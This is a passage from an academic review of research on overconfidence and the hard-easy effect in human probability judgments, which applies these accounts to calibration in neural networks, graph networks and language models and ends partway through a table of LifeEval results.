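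Another of the experiments comes closer to the hard-easy effect. Fifty students saw the results of 12 spins of a coin and judged which of two types of coin had produced them. The first type landed heads 60% of the time. When the second type was fair and nine spins were heads, students were 75% confident in the first type, and the correct probability was 72%. When the second type landed heads only 25% of the time, students were 80% confident for the same result, but the correct probability was 99.8%. They considered how well the spins fitted the first type but largely ignored how badly they fitted the second, so they were slightly overconfident when the coins were hard to tell apart and very underconfident when the coins were easy to tell apart.

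Tversky (1992), in the final report on the same project, extends the idea to general knowledge. People's confidence depends on the balance of arguments for and against an answer, and too little on how good those arguments are. Someone who knows two facts that favour the same state in a pair may then be almost as confident as someone who knows ten. Griffin and Tversky found a similar pattern when students predicted their own moves in a game or those of a stranger they had interviewed for five minutes. Mean confidence was 84% for their own moves and 83% for the stranger's, but accuracy was 81% and 68%.

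In the coin experiments, the number of spins is an exact measure of weight. Questions about American states have no such measure, and the draft acknowledges that everyday evidence often does not divide neatly into strength and weight. The coin experiments are good evidence for the bias where researchers can calculate the right answer, but they leave open whether the same bias causes overconfidence on general-knowledge tests, especially if the hard-easy effect can arise without any bias.

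### How random error can look like bias

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, addressed a contradiction between two bodies of research. People usually appear underconfident in studies where the experimenter knows the correct probability, groups judgments by it, and looks at people's confidence. They usually appear overconfident in calibration studies, which group judgments by confidence and look at how many were right. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could give either result, depending on the grouping. They then reproduced both results with a model in which people report a true judgment plus random error.

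A simulated example shows how this happens. Suppose a person answers 1,200 questions and has a perfectly calibrated private sense of her chances, with 200 answers at each of six levels from 50% to 100%. She reports her private figure half the time, 20 points more a quarter of the time, and 20 points less a quarter of the time. The scale runs from 50% to 100%, so she reports anything lower as 50% and anything higher as 100%. Without these limits, the error would have a variance of .02, the same as Juslin and colleagues estimate for real people. On average, the results are as follows.

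| Level | Accuracy of the answers she reports at this level | Mean report for the answers she privately puts at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 55% |
| 60% | 67% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 83% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 94% | 95% |

She reports 100% for 250 answers, but privately she is certain of only 150 of them and puts 50 at 90% and the other 50 at 80%. She gets 235 right, or 94%, and so appears overconfident by 6 points. In all, she is privately certain of 200 answers. She gets all of these right, but her mean report for them is 95%, so she appears underconfident by 5 points. Grouping her answers by report or by private confidence thus gives opposite results, even though her private judgment is unbiased.

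Across all 1,200 questions her mean report and her accuracy are both 75%, so the error creates no overall overconfidence, but it does create a hard-easy effect. If she answers only the harder half of the questions, where her private figures are 50% to 70%, she gets 60% right and reports 62.5% on average. On the easier half she gets 90% right and reports 87.5% on average. Juslin and colleagues call this a scale-end effect. An error can only raise her report when her private figure is 50%, and can only lower it when the figure is 100%.

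The ends of the confidence scale matter especially for Griffin and Tversky's questions about voting and education, which people answered no better than chance. People could not report confidence below 50%, so at 50% accuracy their overconfidence score could only be zero or positive, and any error in their reports would make it positive.

However, the effect is limited. Juslin and colleagues calculate that scale ends alone would produce 6 points of overconfidence on a test with 50% accuracy. Students in the first German experiment answered 53% of general-knowledge questions correctly and were overconfident by 14 points, so most of their overconfidence needs another explanation.

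### Selection and difficulty in 130 samples

In 1996, Brenner and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evidence that random sampling reduces overconfidence beyond its effect on difficulty. In 2000, Juslin and colleagues provided such evidence, using the results available to them in June 1998 on two-option general-knowledge questions with a confidence scale from 50% to 100%. They classified a sample of questions as representative only if the researchers had defined a population of questions and drawn from it at random. They classified all other samples as selected, even though some may have been close to random, which can only have made the two groups look more alike.

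| | 95 selected samples | 35 representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence score | +9 points | +1 point |
| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 10 points | 3 points |

People were equally confident on both kinds of sample but less accurate on the selected ones, as PMM theory predicts. The last row shows that the near-zero score for the representative samples was not merely the result of large positive and negative scores cancelling out.

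To answer Griffin and Tversky's objection, Juslin and colleagues compared the 12 representative samples on which people got fewer than 70% right with the 29 selected samples that had the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point. Accuracy averaged 65% in both groups. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected samples and 5 on the representative ones, each with a margin of error of 2 points. So Griffin and Tversky were right that people are overconfident on hard random samples, but selection roughly doubled the overconfidence at the same level of difficulty.

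Accuracy was equal, so the difference must come from confidence, which was about 75% on the selected samples and 70% on the representative ones. This fits PMM theory, in which people know when their cues are weak but cannot tell when a good cue is misleading them.

Some representative samples may have been in the hard group only through bad luck, which would have lowered their accuracy and raised their overconfidence scores. Matching samples by accuracy could therefore understate the effect of selection, making the true effect larger than 5 points. A more serious limitation is that the samples came from separate studies, which differed in their topics and participants. Swedish participants were more common among the representative samples and American participants among the selected samples, although the difference between the two kinds of sample also appeared within both the Swedish and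 the non-Swedish data.

### Two further sources of a hard-easy effect

The representative samples still showed a hard-easy effect. Juslin and colleagues measure it by the slope of a line relating each sample's overconfidence score to its accuracy. A slope of 0 means confidence falls by as much as accuracy on harder samples, and a slope of −1 means it does not fall at all. The slope was −.72 for selected samples and −.53 for representative ones, so confidence in the representative samples fell by slightly less than half as much as accuracy.

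Scale ends account for some of this, and so does an effect called linear dependency. Suppose four groups of people each have 75% confidence, and each would get 75% right on an endless supply of questions. On the actual test, two groups happen to get questions that suit them and score 80%, while the other two score 70%. The lucky groups appear underconfident by 5 points and the unlucky ones overconfident by 5. Plotting overconfidence against accuracy gives a slope of −1, although all four groups are perfectly calibrated in the long run. This happens because overconfidence is calculated as confidence minus accuracy, so any luck that raises measured accuracy lowers measured overconfidence, and vice versa.

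In 1999, Klayman, Soll, González-Vallejo and Barlas removed this problem by splitting the questions into two sets, using one to measure how hard a topic is and the other to measure overconfidence. A group that is lucky on the first set is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the second, so luck can no longer create a slope. After this correction, they found no significant hard-easy effect across eight topics of general knowledge.

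Regression is the remaining problem. It arises when confidence and accuracy are related but not perfectly, even if both are measured without error. Suppose a person's true figures for four topics are these:

| Topic | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| Painters | 80% | 70% | +10 points |
| Planets | 70% | 80% | −10 points |
| Inventions | 80% | 90% | −10 points |

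She is overconfident on the two hard topics and underconfident on the two easy ones. Yet she is right, on average, 70% of the time on the topics where she is 70% confident and 80% of the time on those where she is 80% confident. Her results therefore show a hard-easy effect when the topics are sorted by accuracy but good calibration when they are sorted by confidence. Real data show much the same pattern. When Juslin and colleagues plotted the scores against mean confidence instead of accuracy, neither slope differed reliably from zero. The scores stayed near zero for representative samples and at a fairly constant higher level for selected ones.

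Of the two further sources, linear dependency comes from measuring accuracy with too few questions and would disappear on a long enough test. The regression in the example of the four topics would persist, and the test-taker would be just as overconfident about rivers if she took the test again. Juslin and colleagues accept that this kind of regression is a more genuine effect than the others, but doubt that it comes from a bias in how people process information.

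### The slope after correction

Juslin and colleagues corrected for two of the three problems, scale ends and linear dependency, in the 17 representative samples from their own laboratory. For scale ends, they fitted a model of calibrated judgment plus random error to the data, calculated how large a hard-easy effect that error would create, and subtracted it. For linear dependency, they used the method of Klayman and colleagues and swapped the roles of the two sets of questions to get 34 data points from the 17 samples.

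| Correction | Slope (margin of error) | Variation in overconfidence that accuracy explains |
|---|---|---|
| None | −.63 (±.31) | 51% |
| Scale ends | −.41 (±.31) | 31% |
| Linear dependency | −.42 (±.27) | 23% |
| Both | −.20 (±.27) | 6% |

After both corrections, the fitted line predicts overconfidence of only 3 points on a test with 50% accuracy and underconfidence of 6 points on one with 100% accuracy. Juslin and colleagues conclude that these figures, if correct, refute Griffin and Tversky's theory, which depends on a real hard-easy effect.

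That conclusion is too strong for the data. The margin of error includes both a slope of zero and one of −.47, which would be most of the original effect. Juslin and colleagues themselves advise caution, because errors in the two corrections may add up. They corrected only representative samples, so these figures don't show how much of the steeper slope for selected samples would remain after correction.

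The correction for scale ends may also remove too much, because it assumes that any departure from calibration there is random error. Merkle points out that the same error model can produce data very similar to data from models with a genuine bias, such as one in which people neglect the alternative to their chosen answer. A good fit to the calibration data therefore cannot show whether people's reports contain noise, bias or both. The estimated error variance of about .02 probably includes some bias, and subtracting its effects would hide that bias.

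### Does random error make overconfidence unreal?

Brenner and colleagues accept that grouping by confidence and grouping by accuracy give different results, but deny that this casts doubt on overconfidence. Grouping the answers differently does not change mean confidence minus overall accuracy. In the simulated example, this difference is zero across the 1,200 answers, whether they are grouped by her reports or by her private figures. If a group of people averages 75% confidence and 65% accuracy over a whole test, regrouping the answers will not remove the 10-point gap.

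This answers the puzzle about grouping but does not address the scale-end effect, in which random error changes the mean report itself. On the harder half of the questions, it changed the mean by 2.5 points. When this happens, the overconfidence score correctly describes the reports but not the judgments behind them.

Brenner returned to the dispute in *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), a critique of Erev and colleagues. One difficulty for the error account is that nobody can observe a true judgment directly, so researchers and the people who rely on judgments have only the reports. A client whose lawyer is "certain", as in the simulated example, will see 6% of those predictions fail whether the cause is a bias or an error in choosing the number. Harvey (1997) similarly objects that those who attribute overconfidence to regression seem to mean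 something different by the term from what psychologists had set out to explain.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Erev and colleagues ask whether the judgment behind a report is biased, and random error is a serious alternative to bias. If the question is whether reported confidence can be trusted, random error is another reason to distrust it.

### Perfect judges and hopeless judges

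Merkle takes the statistical argument further, and concludes that the hard-easy effect reveals nothing about how people form confidence. If $d$ is the proportion correct on a test and $f$ the mean confidence, the effect is a negative covariance between $d$ and the overconfidence score:

$$\text{cov}(d, f-d) = \text{cov}(d,f) - \text{var}(d).$$

The covariance between overconfidence and accuracy is always negative when accuracy varies more from test to test than mean confidence does. A student who rushes through the experiment and reports confidence at random will show the hard-easy effect, because her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy and so her overconfidence rises when her accuracy falls. A perfect judge, who knows her exact chance of being right on every question, will show it too. Her confidence on a test equals her expected score, so she appears overconfident only when bad luck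 lowers her accuracy.

Merkle then asks how much random error would make the effect disappear. Using the error model, and assuming that all the tests draw their questions from the same source, the effect appears whenever

$$\sigma^2 < E[t(1-t)],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in people's reports and $t$ is the true chance of being right on a question. The right-hand side is the average amount of luck in a single answer. For a realistic mixture of questions, it is .145, while estimates of the error variance run from .015 to .03. Only tests on which people are almost certain of every answer would fail to show the effect.

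The argument also weakens one piece of evidence for PMM theory. Gigerenzer and colleagues had cited pairs of tests on which people were more overconfident about the easier one. Merkle replies that two tests are too few to establish a trend. Across many tests, overconfidence can clearly fall as the tests get easier, even if some pairs show the opposite.

However, Merkle's proof is about the direction of the effect, and its size can still be informative. Suppose a perfect judge takes a series of tests whose true difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each test has 50 questions with the usual mixture of chances, luck alone will give a slope of about −.23. With 1,000 questions per test, the slope will be about −.015. A steep slope on very long tests would therefore rule out a perfect judge, though not regression or scale-end effects.

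Merkle also criticises the popular explanation that people are "insensitive to difficulty". If this only means that confidence varies less than accuracy, it restates the effect without explaining it. It could also mean that people cannot tell how well they did on a test, but students in the German experiments had a fair idea of how many questions they got right. To explain the effect, a theory has to describe a process, as Griffin and Tversky's does, and predict results that random error would not produce.

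### Can a rational person be miscalibrated?

Many psychologists have concluded from calibration studies that people are irrational. The philosopher Kevin Dorst (2023) asks when that conclusion is justified in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*. An earlier draft, *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst, 2020), points out that experimenters observe how confident people are and how often they are right, but not how confident they ought to be given their evidence. Experimenters assume that the confidence people ought to have matches how often they are right.

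The assumption can fail. Suppose an urn contains 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone draws one coin at random and, before tossing it 100 times, asks how confident you are that each toss will land heads. The rational answer is 60% for every toss, but either all the tosses will land heads or none will, so you are bound to be miscalibrated even though you have made no mistake.

In that case, all the answers are right or wrong together. A test of unrelated questions can also mislead if someone has removed many of the questions that people would get right, much as K did with the bottles of wine. Dorst accepts that miscalibration is evidence of irrationality in some simple cases. But standard studies often don't meet the conditions for this, and even rational people can then show a hard-easy effect. As the four topics above illustrate, a person can be right as often as she expects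 at each level of confidence and still be overconfident on whichever topics turn out to be hard.

Dorst therefore proposes that researchers first work out how miscalibrated a rational person would be on a given test, and then compare real people with that figure. This is hard to do for trivia questions, because it requires knowing what evidence people have about, say, Rome and Madrid. The comparison also tests only whether people are rational. A rational person's confidence can exceed her accuracy, and that gap still needs an explanation.

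### The remaining disagreements

The main open question is whether any bias remains once researchers have accounted for selection and random error. Juslin and colleagues set a strict test because random error produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. They would accept that a bias exists only if people were overconfident at most levels of difficulty. Among representative samples with accuracy above 75%, they found none with significant overconfidence. This is strong evidence against a general tendency to be overconfident about factual questions, but weaker evidence against Griffin and Tversky's theory, which also predicts underconfidence when people judge from weak but reliable evidence.

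However, Brenner and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which Ariely, Zauberman and Wallsten reported overconfidence on randomly selected knowledge questions after ruling out statistical artefacts. Wallsten also co-wrote the error account, so one can accept that account and still believe a bias exists.

The answer may also depend on how people express their confidence. When people give a range that they think contains a number, such as the length of a river, too few of the true values fall inside. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of this to random error, but accept that a modest bias remains because people start from a best guess and do not move far enough from it. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes an experiment that used people's choices to infer how certain they were. Participants estimated an uncertain quantity, and missing in one direction was worse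 for them than missing in the other. The less certain they were, the further they should have shifted their estimates away from the worse mistake. They shifted them less than their knowledge warranted, which suggests that they were too sure of their first estimates.

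## What each explanation predicts for a neural network

PMM theory depends on the assumption that people's beliefs about cues match the world they know, which Gigerenzer and colleagues called a bold assumption. There is a mathematical reason to expect a similar match in a neural network, at least on data like its training data.

### Why training favours calibration

A network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss, which is a penalty averaged over the training examples. For classifiers and language models, the penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is also the penalty that temperature scaling uses. This is a proper loss, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the reported probability equals the true one.

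Suppose a network is right on only 60% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. If log loss is applied to its prediction that each answer is right, the average loss is $-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) = 0.696$. The network could reduce this to 0.673 by reporting 60% confidence instead, without changing any of its answers.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, turn this idea into a theorem about yes-or-no outcomes. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model predicts for input $x$, $y$ the outcome, $\ell$ a loss with the true probability as its only minimum, and $D$ the distribution of the data. The model is perfectly calibrated on $D$ if and only if

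$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[\ell(y, f(x))\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[\ell(y, g(f(x)))\bigr] \quad \text{for every function } g,$$

where $g$ replaces each predicted probability with another one. If the model is miscalibrated, the $g$ that replaces each prediction with the actual frequency of the outcome will lower the loss. If it is calibrated, each prediction already equals that frequency, and no $g$ can help. Calibration therefore requires much less than good predictions. A model that guesses on every two-option question and reports 50% is calibrated but useless.

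The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach this point. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a deep network could learn such a correction with a few extra layers, so a well-trained one should have made it already. Simpler models may be unable to. In one of their examples, a number $x$ is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for one class and between −1 and 3 for the other. The true probability of the second class jumps from 0 to 50% at −1 and from 50% to 100% at 1. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve, so it cannot reproduce these jumps. It is overconfident just inside the region where the classes overlap and underconfident just outside it, even though it minimises a proper loss.

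The argument has two further limits. First, the inequality applies to the whole distribution, but training uses a finite sample. If a network memorises its training examples, it can be nearly 100% confident on all of them without penalty but overconfident on new examples from the same distribution. Błasiok and colleagues suggest this is why an earlier generation of image networks, which fitted small datasets perfectly, was poorly calibrated.

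Second, both sides of the inequality refer to the same distribution $D$. On new data, a correction that was useless during training may greatly reduce the loss, but the network has had no chance to learn it. A network can also be miscalibrated on a subset of familiar data. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to language models and note that calibration on a particular quiz requires that no easy improvement remain on that quiz, not just on the training data as a whole. They assume that this holds if the quiz resembles a reasonably large part of the training data. Their theory applies only to models that have not been further trained to follow instructions and that answer without first reasoning in writing.

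### When calibration survives a change of inputs

A change in the data does not always spoil calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derive the exact condition under which it survives covariate shift. Let $\hat{S}$ be the model's confidence, and let $P_s$ and $P_t$ be the distributions of inputs in the original and the new data. Accuracy at each level of confidence stays the same if and only if

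$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_s(X \mid \hat{S})}\bigl[P(\text{correct} \mid X)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_t(X \mid \hat{S})}\bigl[P(\text{correct} \mid X)\bigr].$$

This is the expectation consistency condition, which requires that the inputs to which the model gives, for example, 80% confidence have the same average chance of a correct answer in both sets of data. The proof is that accuracy at a confidence level is the average chance of a correct answer over all inputs at that level, and covariate shift changes the mixture of inputs but not the chance for any one of them.

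In the earlier example, a model gave 80% confidence to both sharp and blurred photographs but was more accurate on the sharp ones. A new set of only blurred photographs violates the condition. A set from another country would satisfy it, even with very unfamiliar scenes, if half the photographs were sharp and half blurred and the model was as accurate on each kind as before.

The condition preserves bad calibration as well as good. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the inputs are single numbers centred on −0.5 in the original data and on 0.5 in the new data. The model's confidence and its chance of being right both depend only on the number's distance from zero. At a distance of 1, the model is 75% confident and 50% accurate in both sets, so its overconfidence stays at 25 percentage points after the shift.

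Many real shifts severely violate the condition. When Dong and colleagues tested one image classifier on sketches of the same kinds of object as in its original image collection, its ECE rose from 1.5 to 55.8 points.

### PMM theory in terms of a network

The terms of PMM theory have fairly natural counterparts in a network.

| PMM theory | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reference class | Training distribution |
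| Cue | Feature of the input |
| Cue validity | Probability of the answer given the feature, as learned in training |
| Ecological validity | True probability of the answer given the feature, on the test data |

The proper-loss argument replaces the assumption that people register frequencies accurately. It also makes the choice of reference class less arbitrary than in Hoffrage's experiment with American cities, because a network's training data are recorded. This helps less with language models, whose training text covers almost every topic. A quiz about German cities matches some small part of that text, but it is hard to tell which part determined the model's confidence.

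Suppose a network has learned the soccer cue, which points to the larger city in 91 of 100 random pairs. A tester keeps all 9 exceptions but only 21 of the other 91 pairs. The network gets 21 of these 30 pairs right, or 70%, but still gives each answer 91% confidence, so it is overconfident by 21 percentage points. If the tester had instead removed only the 9 exceptions, the network would have been underconfident by 9 points.

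The tester has not changed any city's population, so each pair has the same correct answer as before, which makes this a covariate shift. It violates the expectation consistency condition because answers given with 91% confidence are now right only 70% of the time. Item selection is therefore one kind of distribution shift, and the item-selection account predicts that a network relying on this cue will be overconfident under it.

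Gigerenzer and colleagues also use PMM theory to predict that an easy test set and a hard one will produce the same overconfidence if both depart equally from random sampling.

### Where the comparison fails

In PMM theory, a person stops at the first usable cue, whereas a network combines many features. The network may have learned that a city with a Bundesliga team but a long licence-plate code is often fairly small. It would then give lower confidence to some of the 9 exceptions, and the tester's selection would cause less than 21 points of overconfidence. To cause the full 21 points, the tester would have to find pairs on which the network's combined features mislead it. Michael and colleagues note that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for language models and vice versa, so questions that mislead people may not mislead the network.

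Memorisation also affects people and networks differently. In PMM theory, a person can answer some questions from memory, but remembering the populations of Bonn and Heidelberg doesn't make her more certain about other cities. A network uses the same weights for every input, so training that pushes confidence towards 100% on memorised examples can also raise it on new ones. A network can therefore be overconfident on a random sample from its own training distribution, which PMM theory does not predict for a person whose beliefs about cues are correct.

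Finally, a person without a usable cue reports 50%. A network has no such rule, and its softmax function has no separate output for "no evidence". With two classes, the network gives 50% confidence only when the two logits are equal. An input with no useful information still produces logits, and if they are far apart, confidence will be high.

### Confidence that moves half as far as accuracy

Under the other two accounts, confidence varies less than accuracy. Michael and colleagues consider the noisy relationship between confidence and accuracy the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect.

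Suppose that confidence equals accuracy when accuracy is 75%, and changes half as much as accuracy does above or below that point. The middle columns below show the results. The last two columns apply the same rule to a network that is 95% accurate and calibrated on its training distribution.

| Accuracy | Confidence, if equal at 75% | Overconfidence score | Confidence, if equal at 95% | Overconfidence score |
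|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | −10 points | 95% | 0 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 85% | +10 points |
| 55% | 65% | +10 points | 75% | +20 points |

The slope of overconfidence against accuracy is −0.5 in both cases, close to the −0.53 that Juslin and colleagues found for people tested on representative samples.

The crossover point can help tell the accounts apart. In people, random error produces a crossover near 75% because that is the middle of a scale from 50% to 100%. The confidence of a ten-class classifier can be anywhere from 10% to 100%, so a similar error should put the crossover nearer 55%. If the network instead fails to adjust to a change in the data, the crossover should be near its accuracy on the training distribution, provided it was calibrated there. It would then be overconfident on data harder than its training data and underconfident only on easier data.

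### Four predictions

The three accounts differ on four points that researchers can check in a network.

| | Item selection | Random error | Insufficient adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the error | Overconfidence if the test has too many exceptions, underconfidence if it has too few | Overconfidence on hard sets, underconfidence on easy ones | Overconfidence when evidence is strong but unreliable, underconfidence when it is weak but reliable |
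| Overconfidence without item selection? | No, unless the learned probabilities are wrong or out of date | Yes, on hard sets | Yes |
| More overconfidence on selected than on random questions of equal difficulty? | Yes | No | Not from selection itself |
| Does averaging repeated reports remove the error? | No | Partly | No |

Item selection is the only explanation that directly predicts a gap at matched difficulty, like the 5-point gap Juslin and colleagues found in people. The exception in the second row matters for networks because a real change in the environment makes their learned probabilities outdated.

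The last row depends on a result in *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000). When a group or one person estimates the same probability several times, the average may be well calibrated if the estimates differ only by independent random errors. Averaging cannot remove an error that every estimate shares, such as one from misleading questions or a constant bias.

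Averaging repeated reports does not completely remove even purely random error, because the confidence scale has ends. If the simulated person in the previous section reported her confidence in each answer many times and averaged the reports, her ECE would fall from 4.2 points to 2.5, but her overconfidence on the harder half of the questions would not change. Averaging reports about the same answer does not change mean confidence over the whole set, so researchers should look for the improvement at each level of confidence rather than in the overconfidence score.

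How this test applies depends on the network. An ordinary classifier gives the same confidence every time it receives the same image, so it has no error of this kind to average out. A language model that writes its confidence as a number can give a different number each time, so it fits the error account better.

Averaging a network's full set of probabilities also complicates the test, because it lowers the network's confidence whatever the cause of the error. Suppose two runs give "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and a third gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10%. The mean confidence of the three runs is 90%, but the averaged probabilities give "cat" only 63%. A fair test of the error account has to average the confidence in one fixed answer.

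### A theory of overconfidence in graph networks

In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) derives exact predictions for one simple type of graph neural network. A graph is a set of items, called nodes, with links between some of them, such as research papers linked by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node using its neighbours' features and, in many versions, its own.

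In Bahi's basic model, there are two equally common classes, and each node's features consist of a typical value for its class plus random noise. A share $h$ of all links joins nodes of the same class. The network averages the features of a node's neighbours and turns the result into a single logit $t$, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. With many neighbours, the logits of the two classes follow bell curves with means $m$ and $-m$ and the same variance $s^2$. For a positive logit, the network's confidence and its actual accuracy are then

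$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa t}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2m}{s^2}.$$

If the network is calibrated on the training graph, $\kappa = 1$ there. It is overconfident when applied to a graph where $\kappa$ is below 1, and underconfident where $\kappa$ is above 1. Dividing the logits by a temperature of $1/\kappa$ corrects the error exactly.

The value of $\kappa$ on the new graph depends on the shares of same-class links in the two graphs, $h_s$ for training and $h_t$ for testing, and on $\rho$, the strength of the class signal in the features relative to the noise:

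$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\bigr)}{(2h_s-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\bigr)}.$$

If 80% of links in the training graph join nodes of the same class and $\rho = 1$, the formula gives these results.

| Same-class links in the test graph | $\kappa$ | Accuracy of answers given with 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.61 | 97% |
| 80% (as in training) | 1 | 90% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 79% |
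| 60% | 0.28 | 65% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

In the last row, a node's neighbours contain no information about its class, so in PMM theory's terms there is no usable cue. If each node has 20 neighbours, the equations give 98% accuracy and 98% mean confidence on the training graph. On the uninformative graph, accuracy falls to 50% but mean confidence only to about 89%, because random differences between neighbours still produce large logits.

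Extra noise in the features increases $s^2$ but leaves $m$ unchanged, so $\kappa$ can only fall. A network that starts out calibrated will therefore become overconfident.

The theory also shows that a gap at matched difficulty can arise without item selection. For the same network with 20 neighbours per node, either extra feature noise or fewer same-class links could reduce accuracy to 80%. Mean confidence would be about 96% with the noise and 92% with fewer same-class links, so overconfidence would differ by about 4 points even though accuracy is the same and no nodes were selected.

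### Tests of the graph theory

Bahi first tested the theory on simulated graphs. Across many combinations of $h_s$, $h_t$ and $\rho$, the predicted temperature correlated at 0.99 with the one that worked best on labelled test data, with an average error of 0.11. This confirms the mathematics, but the simulated graphs satisfied most of the theory's assumptions.

The harder test used five real graphs, to which Bahi added feature noise. Confidence minus accuracy rose steadily with the noise on all five. It went from 7 points to 29 on the minesweeper graph and from −7 to 57 on roman-empire. The gap therefore changed sign on roman-empire, although Bahi writes that it never does. The theory assumes the model is calibrated before noise is added, so the direction of change is a fairer test than the sign, and the theory predicted the direction correctly on all five graphs.

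A single temperature, fitted using the test labels, reduced ECE to 2.4 points or less on every graph. This supports the idea that the shift rescales the logits more or less uniformly. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because Bahi fitted these temperatures rather than predicting them from the properties of the real graphs.

Recalibration was unreliable without the correct answers for the new data. A temperature fitted on the training graph raised ECE on roman-empire from 14.5 to 20.6 points. Bahi also estimated accuracy on the new data from the network's outputs. On the graph amazon-ratings, the estimate was 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, and the resulting temperature raised ECE from 8.5 to 43.2 points.

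The exact results apply to linear networks whose nodes have many neighbours, and Bahi expects them to hold only qualitatively for deep networks. Still, the theory shows how two of the accounts of human miscalibration can overlap. In Griffin and Tversky's coin experiments, the correct judgment depended on the strength of the evidence multiplied by its weight, and students paid too little attention to weight. In a graph network, the correct log-odds are the logit multiplied by $\kappa$, but a network with fixed weights continues to use the logit alone, as if $\kappa$ were 1. It makes no adjustment at all, which is the extreme case of the students' insufficient adjustment. PMM theory predicts the same error for someone whose cue validities are out of date.

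The two accounts make different predictions for familiar data. If the training data include both reliable and unreliable evidence, and the network can tell them apart, a proper loss penalises it for treating them alike. PMM theory, as applied here to networks, therefore predicts good calibration on random samples of each kind of evidence. A general tendency to neglect reliability would cause overconfidence on the unreliable evidence even when the data are familiar.

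## Language models on questions of controlled difficulty

Of the three accounts, only item selection predicts that difficulty alone will not cause overconfidence. Testing this requires questions that vary in difficulty but were chosen without regard to whether a model fails them. Michael and colleagues built such a set, LifeEval, and tested the same models on it and on five existing question sets.

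### Eleven models on existing tests

The study covers eleven language models from 2024 and 2025. Their developers market five as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the other six are ordinary chat models. Mean stated confidence across all the question sets was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the models' averages differ widely between sets.

| Question set | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
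|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 82% | 94% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 92% | 82% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 84% | 59% | +25 points |

This looks like the human hard-easy effect. (On the remaining set, HaluEval, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied. About half of these answers were true, and the models' mean confidence in them was 69%.)

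The same logic puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models got at least 95% of them right, with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven got 37% right on average, with a mean confidence of 78%. The second group's accuracy was 59 points lower than the first's, but its confidence was only 16 points lower.

These comparisons are rough because the sets differ in subject, length and number of options. The models were almost equally accurate on SciQ and SAT-EN, but 9 points less confident on SAT-EN, so something other than difficulty also affects their confidence.

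### LifeEval

In one LifeEval question, an American man has lived to at least 25, and the model has to guess the age at which he will die and give its confidence that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. All 808 questions have this form, but they differ in the person's sex, the age already reached and the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

Nobody knows when a particular man will die, but life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the probability $q_i$ that someone of his sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For a person who has reached age $a$, the probability that a guess of $k$ is right to within $r$ years is

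$$p(k, r \mid a) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} (1-q_j),$$

where the product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. Suppose that 30% of the men who reach 100 die at that age, 35% of those who reach 101 die at 101, and 40% of those who reach 102 die at 102. For a man who has reached 100, a guess of 101 with a margin of 1 year has a probability of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.40, or 73%.

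Michael and colleagues compare the model's confidence with this probability. They define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the highest probability any guess could have.

At a margin of 1 year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and the true probability was 92.0%. Between the two margins, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points and confidence rose by 46, a little over half as much.

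The averages hide large differences between models. In the table below, the slope is the increase in overconfidence for each unit of difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means it does not adjust at all.

| Model | Type | True probability | Confidence | Slope | Multiples of 5% | Clear use of life tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | .053 | 29.0% | 71.5% |
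| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | .092 | 18.0% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | .180 | 90.1% | 0.1% |
| o3 | reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | .189 | 69.8% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | .192 | 48.9% | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | .327 | 98.8% | 0.3% |
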